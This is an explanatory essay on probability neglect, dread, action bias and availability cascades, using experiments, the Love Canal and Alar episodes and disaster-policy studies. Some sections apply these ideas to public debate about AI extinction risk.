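A person can know the odds of a disaster and still react as if the odds made no difference. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) attributed this mainly to strong emotion. In one of his examples, some travellers stay at home after a plane crash, although they accept that the risk of flying is tiny. They haven't overestimated the risk, so the availability heuristic doesn't explain their choice.

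### Three errors that look alike

A person's response to a risk can be written as w(p) × v(x), where v(x) is how bad the outcome x feels, p is how likely the person thinks it is, and w(p) is the weight they give that probability. The weight comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between risks. For someone who went by expected harm, w(p) would equal p, so halving the probability would halve the response.

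In an invented example, four people each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing something that a calm person would value at $1,000. The first makes no error. The second easily recalls such losses and so believes the chance is 1 in 100. The third knows the odds but dreads the loss so much that it feels ten times as bad. The fourth gives every small probability a weight of 1 in 100. The table shows what each would pay to remove the risk, assuming they believe any figure they hear.

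| Error | Hears no figure | Hears "1 in 1,000" | Hears "1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Availability | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Dread | $10 | $10 | $1 |
| Probability neglect | $10 | $10 | $10 |

At first, all three errors lead to the same overpayment. An accurate figure for the risk corrects the availability error. It doesn't remove dread, but a person who feels dread still pays a tenth as much for a tenth of the risk, while a person who neglects probability pays $10 whatever the risk.

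Availability and probability neglect are harder to tell apart in real cases. Sunstein suggests that availability is a less likely explanation when people have been told the odds and ignored them. But people also ignore figures from officials they distrust. Their estimate of the probability, p, then stays the same, and the weight they give it, w, may be normal.

A high v(x) can be reasonable, and some scholars think the public has a "rival rationality", different from the experts' but just as sound. Sunstein accepts that people care about suffering and about who bears a risk, but he thinks probability neglect explains much of their disagreement with experts. To test that, researchers have to vary the probability while keeping the outcome the same.

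### Electric shocks, kisses and cash

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. They asked other participants about a possible $20 penalty instead. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when its probability was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. The median payment to avoid the shock was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the payment only 1.4-fold.

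*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports that people would pay a median of $19.86 to avoid a certain shock. Dividing what they would pay to avoid a less likely shock by that figure gives a rough estimate of the weight they gave its probability, with certainty weighted at 1. A 1% chance of a shock had a weight of 0.35 and a 99% chance a weight of 0.50. For a $20 penalty, the weights were 0.05 and 0.90. So people gave a 1% chance of a shock about 35 times the weight its probability warranted, and a 99% chance only about half.

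*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* argues that emotion makes the weighting curve more S-shaped, steeper near impossibility and certainty and flatter in between. *Valuing Money and Things* explains the weak response to the odds without relying on fear. People can multiply $20 by 1% and get a rough answer, but a shock isn't a number, so they have nothing to multiply. If that is right, valuations of other non-monetary things should also respond weakly to the odds, even when those things aren't frightening.

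FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication, which failed. It repeated another experiment from the same paper as the shock study, in which 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the chance of getting either was 1%, 70% chose the kiss, but only 35% did when the prize was certain. In the replication, which had 7,218 participants, 47% chose the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. That is strong evidence against the kiss result. The entry lists no replication of the shock result, but that result comes from the same paper and relies on the same theory, so it deserves less confidence than its fame suggests.

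### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein tried a more realistic question on 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the question either simply mentioned cancer or described it as gruesome and intensely painful. Zeckhauser and Sunstein later repeated the study with 67 students at Harvard Law School. The average payments were:

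| Study and description | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, gruesome | $212 | $250 | 1.2 |

At Harvard, the gruesome description multiplied the payment for the smaller risk by 3.6 but barely changed the payment for the larger one, which is what a flatter w would produce. If the description had only made the cancer seem worse, it would have raised both payments by the same proportion.

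The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In Chicago, the difference between the plain and gruesome ratios was not statistically significant. Zeckhauser and Sunstein report that it was significant at Harvard, but the four groups there had only 13 to 20 students each. Nobody paid anything, and students chose from a list that jumped from $0 to $25 and ended at "$800 or more", so they could not have answered $6 for the smaller risk and $60 for the larger one.

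The two studies agree more clearly that a tenfold increase in risk raised payments far less than tenfold, even with the plain description. The word "cancer" may already have been frightening enough to cause this, but people also respond weakly to differences between small probabilities when little emotion is involved. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered about the same insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one of the figures, and few people have any sense of what such a figure means on its own. Seeing several figures together helps only a little. In another study he cites, people would pay just 20% more to reduce the risk of serious injury by three times as much.

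### A shock with a real price

Hypothetical questions may encourage careless answers, so Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked 70 students from the same Harvard class how much they would demand to accept a shock. If a student asked for less than the experimenters were willing to pay, the deal was supposed to go ahead at the experimenters' price. Some students considered a guaranteed shock and others a 1% chance of one, either that day or a year later.

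The median demand for a shock that day was $50, whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. For a shock in a year, the median was $100 if it was certain and $50 if it had a 1% chance. The averages were much higher, between $661 and $1,966, because a few students asked for very large sums. Neither the probability nor the delay made a statistically significant difference, although the researchers had expected a year of waiting to make students more anxious and raise their price.

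With groups as small as 12, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of probability, though it is very unlikely to have missed a hundredfold one. It also had no cash version for comparison, so it can't show that fear caused the insensitivity. Some students may have wanted a minimum fee just for taking part.

### Worry without a change in behaviour

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) challenged the usual assumption that people decide by combining how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. They hypothesized that what people feel while deciding plays a separate role. In experiments they reviewed, people waiting for a possible shock had stronger physical reactions when they expected a more intense one, but the probability of receiving it made no difference.

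People can take probability into account in their decisions even when it barely affects their feelings. Sunstein describes an experiment in which people set the highest price they would pay for risky investments. The probability of a loss affected their prices but hardly changed how worried they said they were. A poll that measures worry may therefore make people seem less sensitive to probability than they are when spending their own money. Voters asking for a law usually aren't in that position, because other people may pay for it.

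Anger can also make people less sensitive to probability. In a study that Sunstein cites, people reacted the same way to a 1-in-100,000 risk and a 1-in-1,000,000 risk when the source was nuclear waste, a danger that someone else had imposed on them. They did respond to the difference when the source was radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses. Outrage over sexual deepfakes could likewise make people less sensitive to how likely the harm is.

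### Small risks rounded to zero

People who neglect probability can underreact as well as overreact. Sunstein reports that people deciding whether to insure against unlikely losses tend either to treat the risk as zero and pay little or nothing, or to pay far more than the expected loss. They seem to ask whether they are safe or unsafe, when it would be more useful to ask how large the risk is.

In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. But someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips, so their total risk is about 1 in 100.

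Ignoring a tiny risk can still be sensible for one person with limited time and many other worries, but a government can't use the same excuse. In Sunstein's example, a 1-in-500,000 risk faced by 200 million people would be expected to kill 400 of them.

Lawmakers who underrate the risk of a disaster until it happens may therefore switch suddenly from thinking "safe" to thinking "unsafe". Availability helps explain why they think of the risk at all, and probability neglect helps explain why they might react in much the same way to an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 as to one of 1 in 100,000.

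### Action bias

Zeckhauser and Sunstein use "action bias" for a tendency to take precautions that the expected benefits don't justify. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, for example, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the extra driving almost certainly increased the drivers' risk of dying. Their *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2009), a shorter version of the argument, credits the term to a 2000 article by Patt and Zeckhauser.

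The bias grows stronger when officials can claim credit for acting or would be blamed for doing nothing. Maor also gives claiming credit as a motive for deliberate overreaction. Zeckhauser and Sunstein illustrate blame with American policy on arsenic in drinking water. Three days before leaving office, the Clinton administration proposed cutting the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration suspended the change, then reversed itself after a public outcry. One estimate put the annual cost per household at $0.86 in districts with over a million households and $163 in districts with 101 to 500. Those figures favour a stricter standard in large districts than in small ones, but the limit of 10 parts per billion became law everywhere.

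Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that a precaution may be worthwhile because it calms people, even if it prevents little harm. They compare airport screening to the sound of a police horse at night, which reassures residents even though a patrol car would catch more criminals. But a visible precaution can also remind people of the danger. Posting police at college doors to prevent shootings, for instance, might make students more afraid.

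### Using fear on purpose

If people respond to images more than to odds, governments can use images to draw attention to risks the public ignores. Sunstein advises governments that want to warn people about a serious danger to show the worst case and leave out the statistics. Some of the most effective anti-smoking campaigns have done this with vivid pictures of illness and death.

Campaigners can do the same. American environmental groups wanted federal agencies to describe the worst case whenever they assessed a project's effects, partly because they expected it to alarm the public. Federal rules required this until the Reagan administration dropped the requirement in the 1980s, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989. Sunstein thinks both sides understood that a worst case would get public attention, and that the government may have feared it would get too much.

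Sunstein argues that this is acceptable, though critics might call it manipulation, if the danger is real and the government answers to voters, who are likely to rebel against objectionable manipulation. Companies that want people to take risks already use similar techniques. But voters can object to an exaggerated campaign only if they notice the exaggeration, which is hard for people who neglect probability.

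Fear is also much easier to create than to reduce. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a tiny risk made people more concerned, even when most of the discussion was reassuring. His examples of public alarm that persisted despite low odds include the waste site at Love Canal, the pesticide Alar and the shark attacks of 2001. He found no proven way to calm such fears, and suggested that changing the subject might work best.

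### Is fear of AI extinction probability neglect?

Critics of concern about AI extinction can make the same accusation. Their argument has three premises:

1. Human extinction is a horrifying outcome, and horrifying outcomes make people neglect probability.
2. The probability that AI will cause extinction is tiny.
3. People who worry about it would want much the same action even if the probability were far lower.

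If all three are true, the worry is a poor guide to policy. The first is plausible, although the evidence for it is mixed. Even if it is true, it shows only that neglect is a risk here, and it applies to every catastrophe, including those that deserve attention.

The usual reply is to deny the second premise. In surveys, many AI researchers have put the probability of extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more. People who accept such an estimate aren't inflating a negligible risk. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths.

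Critics can answer that little evidence supports these numbers. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, and a researcher asked for a percentage may be turning a feeling into a number. This objection is reasonable, but it is no longer a charge of probability neglect. If researchers believe 5% when the truth is one in a million, their mistake is in p, not in w. Showing that they are wrong would take evidence about AI, not just evidence that they fear extinction.

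Weak evidence about a risk doesn't make its probability small. Suppose one expert puts the probability at 10% and another, equally credible, puts it at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 0.1%, or fifty times lower. Both are recognised ways to combine forecasts, and a legislator could reasonably be unsure which to use.

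Sunstein makes an exception for cases like this, where nobody can assign a probability. He considers it reasonable to compare each option's worst outcome and choose the least bad. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that strict Bayesians would disagree, because they think people should always estimate a probability, however roughly. The rule also works poorly if every option has a terrible worst case. For example, someone could argue that restricting AI might prevent it from stopping a deadly pandemic, and then the rule alone wouldn't settle whether to restrict it.

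Only the third premise describes probability neglect, and it is easy to test badly. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, so a person could support a cheap safety measure at both 5% and one in a million without ignoring the odds. They would be neglecting probability if they were willing to make the same very large sacrifice in both cases. Researchers could test this by giving separate groups different probabilities and asking how much each group would sacrifice.

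People who dismiss AI extinction as too unlikely to think about are also neglecting probability if they would say the same whether the odds were 1 in a billion or 1 in 100.

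## Availability cascades: from private alarm to public demand

In most of the experiments described so far, each person judged a risk alone. Outside a laboratory, people hear what their neighbours think before they make up their minds. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued that this is how a few people's worry can grow into a national demand for a law. In what they called an availability cascade, talk about a risk makes it seem more plausible, which produces more talk.

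### Learning from others and keeping their approval

People in a cascade partly learn from each other. In one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, Ames seems to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have dismissed the idea as silly, but takes it seriously once two people believe it. By the time Entin hears about the dump, all his friends think it is dangerous, and he assumes they can't all be wrong. Ames may be the only one with any evidence. The others are still acting reasonably, since someone who knows nothing about chemicals often does well to go by what other people seem to know.

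People also want approval. A resident who thinks the dump is harmless may keep quiet so that her neighbours don't think her callous. An official may sound worried about a spill he considers trivial, in case the public later turns against anyone who seemed unconcerned. Kuran and Sunstein call this "reputational insurance". They cite an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people matched lines by length. Many gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, had given it. Far fewer did so when one of the others gave a different answer.

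These two motives strengthen each other. If Cotton only pretends to agree, Entin still counts him as a believer, and every new believer makes it more awkward to disagree. People also hear about the danger constantly and hear fewer doubts, so the danger becomes easier to recall and the doubts harder. The remaining doubters may start to wonder what they have missed.

### One person's threshold

Small differences between groups can decide whether a cascade happens. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group who would have to join first. The same idea applies to speaking out, and a group of ten people is enough to illustrate it.

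Suppose ten people live near a dump. One will complain whatever the others do, so her threshold is 0. Another will complain once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to a threshold of 9. The first complaint prompts the second person to complain, their two complaints prompt the third, and eventually all ten are complaining.

If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first person would still complain, but nobody would join her because everyone else would be waiting for at least two complaints. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, a difference an opinion poll would probably miss. Yet a reporter visiting both neighbourhoods would find one in uproar and the other almost silent, even though their dumps are identical.

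Because of cascades, similar publics can react very differently to similar events. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of nuclear power, which people widely accepted in France but feared in the United States. *Precautions against What* (Sunstein, 2005) also uses cascades to help explain why nations fear different risks. Countries differ in many other ways, though, so a contrast between two of them is weak evidence for a cascade.

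The silent neighbourhood is only one complaint short of a cascade. If an outsider adds a second complaint, both people with a threshold of 2 complain too. That makes four complaints, and the rest soon follow.

### Availability entrepreneurs

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneur" for a person or group that works to make a risk prominent in public discussion. They may work for a campaign group, a company, a newspaper or the government, and their motives may be selfish or altruistic. They pick out striking incidents and compare them to disasters that people remember, as when opponents of nuclear power warn of "another Three Mile Island". They also give journalists selected information that is ready to print.

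Groups that publicise vivid cases to win public support often compete. Businesses that want to limit damages in lawsuits publicise the millions awarded over a spilled cup of coffee, while their opponents publicise victims who received very little. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the side with less money can win if it times its campaign well, because a cascade brings it new supporters.

Most availability entrepreneurs probably believe what they say. They are as prone to the availability heuristic as anyone else, and they spend their time with people who share their fears. They can also do a lot of good. For example, if everyone privately dislikes second-hand smoke but thinks complaining would look petty, someone has to complain before others will.

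### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local board of education for $1. The area became a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses, with a school and a playground on the canal site. In the mid-1970s, heavy rain brought some of the chemicals to the surface.

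Kuran and Sunstein describe what followed as a cascade. Local newspapers reported residents' stories of burnt children and black sludge. Tests found carcinogens in basements near the dump, at low levels that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening. In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife who had read the newspaper stories, started a petition and went door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association and the leading availability entrepreneur of the episode. She later took a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol to keep Love Canal in the news.

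In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and wanted pregnant women and children under two to move out temporarily. Gibbs asked what the dump would do to everyone else. Governor Hugh Carey, who faced a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter declared a federal emergency. Some scientists soon suggested that officials had overstated the danger, but by then anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked fierce criticism.

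In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. That month, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress then passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. The EPA had been drafting such a law before Love Canal became famous, so a proposal was ready when it became politically possible to pass one.

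Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone, and wrote as if the contamination itself were in doubt. Later research supports them only in part. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, described the site as seriously contaminated. They followed 5,052 former residents and found 304 cancers between 1979 and 1996, about 5% fewer than expected from rates in the rest of New York State, excluding New York City. The margin of error allows for an increase of about 5% at most. Bladder cancer was 44% more common than expected and kidney cancer 48%, but the numbers were small enough that chance could explain both. Other studies have linked these cancers to chemicals similar to those at the site.

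Deaths followed a similar pattern. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) found no clear difference in the overall death rate, but deaths from accidents, suicide and other external causes were 41% higher than expected. The researchers couldn't rule out chemical damage to the nervous system or psychological stress as causes. If stress was responsible, the alarm or the evacuation may have contributed to the excess deaths.

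The chromosome study, however, was as poor as Kuran and Sunstein thought. It had no control group, its subjects were volunteers, and the laboratory staff knew whose samples they were examining. A better study found no excess of abnormalities.

Activists tell the story differently. According to CHEJ's *Love Canal Factpack*, consultants recommended covering the canal with clay and installing drains, but the city did almost nothing. In 1978 the state health department found high levels of chemicals and more reproductive problems among women living beside the canal. On this account, residents were reacting to the state's findings and the city's inaction. Thirty years later, Scott (2008) reported that the department's preliminary findings included higher rates of birth defects among former residents. Gibbs still accused the department of a "final whitewash" because it had looked at only a few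 health problems.

The later studies also can't show what would have happened if everyone had stayed, because they followed people the government had relocated. The cancer study also left out cases diagnosed before 1979. The studies make a large rise in total cancers or deaths unlikely but don't rule out smaller harms. The residents had good reason to worry in 1978, even though some of the most frightening claims turned out to be wrong.

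Superfund paid to clean up sites all over the country, so whether it was an overreaction is a separate question. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, recalls that people called Love Canal a "warning signal" for other communities, an example of what Slovic calls signal value. Kuran and Sunstein argue that waste sites were a minor risk nationally. Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to them by 1994, while tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year. Kuran and Sunstein believe cheaper measures to improve diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year, but give no calculation.

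### Alar

Apple growers sprayed their trees with a chemical called Alar to keep the fruit from falling too early. About 1% of it was UDMH, which Kuran and Sunstein describe as a carcinogen. In January 1989, halfway through a two-year study, the manufacturer, Uniroyal, had found extra tumours in rodents exposed to high levels of UDMH, but not in those exposed to moderate amounts of Alar. From these early results, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimated that 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children would develop cancer, or about 1 in 4,200 of those exposed.

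The NRDC planned to repeat its message through so many outlets that shoppers couldn't avoid it. *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. Many schools stopped serving apples. One person called to ask whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. By the time the EPA announced its risk estimate of 1 in 111,000, demand had collapsed. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States later that year, apparently to avoid a costly dispute with regulators. The apple industry in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months.

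The EPA later lowered its estimate to 1 in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that David Rall and Philip Landrigan disagreed, arguing in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the campaign had rested on solid science. The growers sued CBS, which broadcast *60 Minutes*, and lost because they couldn't prove that the programme's statements were false, which is weaker than a finding that the statements were true.

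Kuran and Sunstein doubt that withdrawing Alar would have passed a cost-benefit test. The NRDC's figures imply that 20 to 26 million children had been exposed. At the EPA's final risk estimate of 1 in 250,000, about 80 to 100 of them would develop cancer from it. If withdrawing Alar prevented a similar number of cancers, Washington State lost $1.2 million to $1.6 million for each one. That isn't obviously too much, but it leaves out losses in other states and any harm to children who ate less fruit. If the United Nations panel was right, the withdrawal prevented no cancers.

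Love Canal and Alar remain standard examples. Zeckhauser and Sunstein used both in their later work on overreaction, though neither was as clearly a false alarm as that use suggests.

### Telling a cascade from justified learning

When several people believe that a dump is dangerous, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached that belief independently. Suppose you think the danger is 10% likely, and that a test detects danger in 80% of dangerous dumps but also in 20% of safe ones. One positive result raises the probability to about 31%, and three independent positive results raise it to about 88%. If one person got a positive result and two others are sincerely repeating it, the probability should stay at 31%.

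Kuran and Sunstein don't count an alarm as a cascade if millions of people notice the same danger at once and react independently, as they could after a plane crash. But they treat the reaction to the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people, as a rapid cascade. Rumours of terrorism spread, and officials who apparently didn't believe them took them seriously in public. To tell a cascade from independent reactions, one would have to know who influenced whom.

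If people sound much more worried in public than in an anonymous poll, many of them are probably speaking to win approval. Kuran and Sunstein recommend such polls to governments, but they don't report one for Love Canal, where they thought it obvious that people had misrepresented their views. Such polls don't identify people who sincerely believe something only because others do.

The theory as a whole is hard to refute. Kuran and Sunstein write that a reader who thinks the evidence justified the response in one of their examples is disputing only that example. They also discuss an apparent counterexample from the 1980s, when many gay men continued to have unprotected sex despite heavy media coverage of AIDS. They attribute this to other influences, such as sexual desire and group norms, and admit that they can't say exactly why some cases fit the theory better than others. Claims about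 a particular cascade are easier to test. Interviews might count against one by showing, for example, that most of the worried residents had seen chemicals in their own basements.

Writers often use the term for beliefs they already reject. Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020), for instance, applies it to political opinions that people supposedly express under pressure from partisan media and universities. Kuran and Sunstein use it more evenly, and their list of cascades includes the civil rights movement, the campaign against smoking and the rise of the religious right. The term describes how a belief spreads, so it can apply to true beliefs as well as false ones.

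### Cascades in arguments about AI

Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, calls the availability cascade the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. His post *Availability Cascades* doesn't mention AI, but its argument applies to both sides of the AI debate. He thinks politicians, activists, professors and the news media all try to start cascades, and that startup founders do the same for their products. He also warns that the size of a cascade can't show whether its topic is important.

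Someone who thinks the fear of AI is exaggerated could explain it much as Kuran and Sunstein explain the Alar scare. In this account, a few researchers make frightening predictions, journalists repeat them, and politicians find it safer to sound worried. Someone who shares the fear could give a similar account of enthusiasm for AI, in which founders and investors promise a revolution, companies buy the products because their competitors have, and nobody wants to seem behind the times. Both accounts could be accurate whether AI is safe or dangerous.

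Agreement among AI researchers who think extinction is a serious possibility is some evidence for their view if they reached their estimates separately, from their own knowledge of the technology, but much weaker evidence if they mostly picked up the figures from each other. The same is true of agreement among researchers who think the risk is negligible.

### Complacency can spread too

Kuran and Sunstein concede that a cascade can also make people ignore a serious danger. In one of their hypothetical cases, the public treats anyone who calls global warming a grave problem as a fanatic. People who privately share the concern keep quiet, so demand for action builds more slowly.

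The same could happen with loss of control of AI. A legislator who takes the risk seriously might say nothing for fear of ridicule, and colleagues might take the silence to mean that no sensible person is worried. In the threshold example, two people in the quiet neighbourhood would have complained if they had heard one more complaint, so the silence was poor evidence that the dump was safe.

Complacency may also be harder to correct than alarm. The panic at Love Canal led to years of health studies, so people could eventually check their fears against the results. If people are too embarrassed to mention a risk, researchers may struggle to get funding to study it.

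## Inside the legislature: from public demand to statute

Once the public is alarmed, a legislator may vote for a badly aimed law because she misjudges the risk as her voters do, or because they want the law and she wants to keep her seat. Observers can't tell which from her vote alone, but a briefing on the statistics could change her vote only if she had misjudged the risk.

### Do politicians make the same mistakes?

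Politicians might judge risks better than other people because they have staff, experience and a strong reason to get things right, but for a long time few economists checked whether they do. Viscusi and Gayer cite a count in which 95.5% of behavioural economics articles proposing policies to correct people's mistakes contained no analysis of policymakers' own thinking.

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to several common errors as ordinary citizens. One comparison covered 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens. The politicians were more inclined to persist with a course of action because they had already spent money on it, and more attached to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. These findings don't directly test the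 availability heuristic, and attachment to the status quo would, if anything, slow a legislature's response to a disaster.

In a Dutch experiment, Vis and Stolwijk (*In 'A League of Their Own?'*) compared 211 elected local politicians with a group of students. Some politicians read that 23 people were causing a nuisance in their town, and others read that 53 were. The two groups of politicians rated the problem as about equally important and set aside about the same budget, even though they said, when asked directly, that the budget should depend on the number. Psychologists call this scope neglect. It resembles probability neglect, except that people ignore the size of the problem instead of its probability. The students did respond to the number, but the difference between them and the politicians may have been due to chance.

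The same politicians also made conjunction errors, which means judging a narrow event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Some estimated the chance of an earthquake in Groningen, a northern province known for earthquakes, while others estimated the chance of any natural disaster in the eastern half of the country, which the researchers took to include Groningen. Estimates were higher for the earthquake, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Politicians did not make the error in a similar test about terrorism.

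Scope neglect and conjunction errors do not show that politicians judge likelihood by what they can easily recall. The Dutch survey included three tests under the heading of availability and found no bias in politicians or students. But one of these tested whether asking about money first made people prefer a cheaper policy, a very different question from whether a recent flood makes floods seem more likely. Vis and Stolwijk had also planned to include a version of Tversky and Kahneman's letters test, but dropped it after a trial run suggested it would jeopardise the rest of the survey.

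Vis reviewed the wider literature in *Heuristics and Political Elites' Judgment and Decision-Making* and concluded that political elites rely on availability, but that researchers know very little about when. Cruz (2022), in *Informed about whom?*, notes that it was still unclear whether politicians pay more attention to individual episodes than to statistics, a question that researchers have studied at length in ordinary citizens. Vis and Stolwijk describe an earlier experiment in which Dutch members of parliament were less prone than students to give too much weight to very small odds, though it tested risk-taking in general rather than responses to disasters.

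There is decent evidence that people in office still make errors of judgement, but much less evidence about the error that matters most after a disaster.

### What voters reward

Even legislators who judge risks perfectly have to win elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the vote for the president's party at the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They did not detect any gain in votes from preparedness spending.

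Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. They estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million. The extra spending cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented roughly $7.37 of damage within one cycle. The benefit continues after that, but each later cycle counts for about a third less, because flood defences wear out and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. The total benefit over all cycles is about $15 for each dollar spent.

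Given the standard error of that estimate, the first-cycle saving could be anything from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average, and if governments do the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will prevent less damage than the last one did. But even the low end is more than the dollar spent. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

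Fear may have little to do with this pattern. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, so they may simply have been voting for the money. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would have rewarded it in that form. The study is good evidence that presidents gained little from prevention, but weak evidence that voters had misjudged the risk. A preliminary analysis of Senate elections also put the reward for preparedness near zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to settle the matter.

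Voters seem to value preparedness more in surveys than in elections. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically assume, wrongly, that the public prefers relief. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research in which people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information about its advantages, rather than because they lacked experience of disasters. Survey respondents can say they like flood defences without giving anything up, so actual votes are better evidence of what a politician stands to gain. But voters may respond to prevention that they can see. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact made grants to selected communities, with businesses and local leaders closely involved. Relative to the previous election, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9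 percentage points better in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the communities may have differed in other ways.

If the surveys are right, some legislators are responding to a demand their voters don't have. The Loop's *Rules of thumb can lead to politicians misjudging voters' reactions* reports 12 such misjudgements in two high-profile party decisions, and attributes them to availability or the related habit of judging by resemblance. A politician may therefore be calm about the risk itself and still make these errors when guessing what the public will think of her.

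### When other news crowds out a disaster

Officials respond more to disasters that are on television, but the coverage may not be the cause, since the worst disasters attract both cameras and aid. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg separated the effect of coverage from that of severity by looking at events, such as the Olympic Games, that push a disaster off the news without making it any less severe. They studied whether the American government sent relief after 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002.

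Two storms in India illustrate the method. One killed 250 people when there was little other news. American networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. About a year later, another storm killed 278 people. That same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting instead of the storm, whose victims got no US government relief.

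Across the whole sample, a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. A disaster at the busiest time for news needed about six times as many as one at the quietest. Coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points on average, but by about 70 points (standard error 25) for disasters that were covered only because there was little other news. Some kinds of disaster are also much harder to film. A food shortage needed nearly 39,000 times as many deaths as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage.

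These results show that publicity changed decisions, but not why. The footage may have moved an ambassador, or the ambassador may have expected it to move the public and acted to protect the government's image. Eisensee and Strömberg discuss several such mechanisms and don't claim to know which one explains the decisions. Declaring a disaster was also much easier than passing a statute. One official could do it, and until 2002 a declaration let the mission spend no more than $25,000 immediately.

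### Kingdon's streams as a procedure

Passing a statute requires many people to agree before they lose interest. Kingdon's three streams can serve as a list of what must be in place by then. In a hypothetical case, an old dam collapses and kills 60 people with four months left in the state's legislative session.

Lawmakers first have to accept a description of the problem. The dam collapse could be described as an act of nature, one owner's negligence or a failure of state inspection, and only the last leads naturally to a new inspection law. Dam owners, engineers and bereaved families will each push for the description that suits them. Then somebody has to supply a bill. Finally, the political conditions have to be right, which might mean a sympathetic governor, a committee chair who isn't hostile and a public still paying attention. Kingdon called a person who brings these elements together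 a "policy entrepreneur". This person has a dam bill to offer, and may also be the availability entrepreneur who made people worry about dams.

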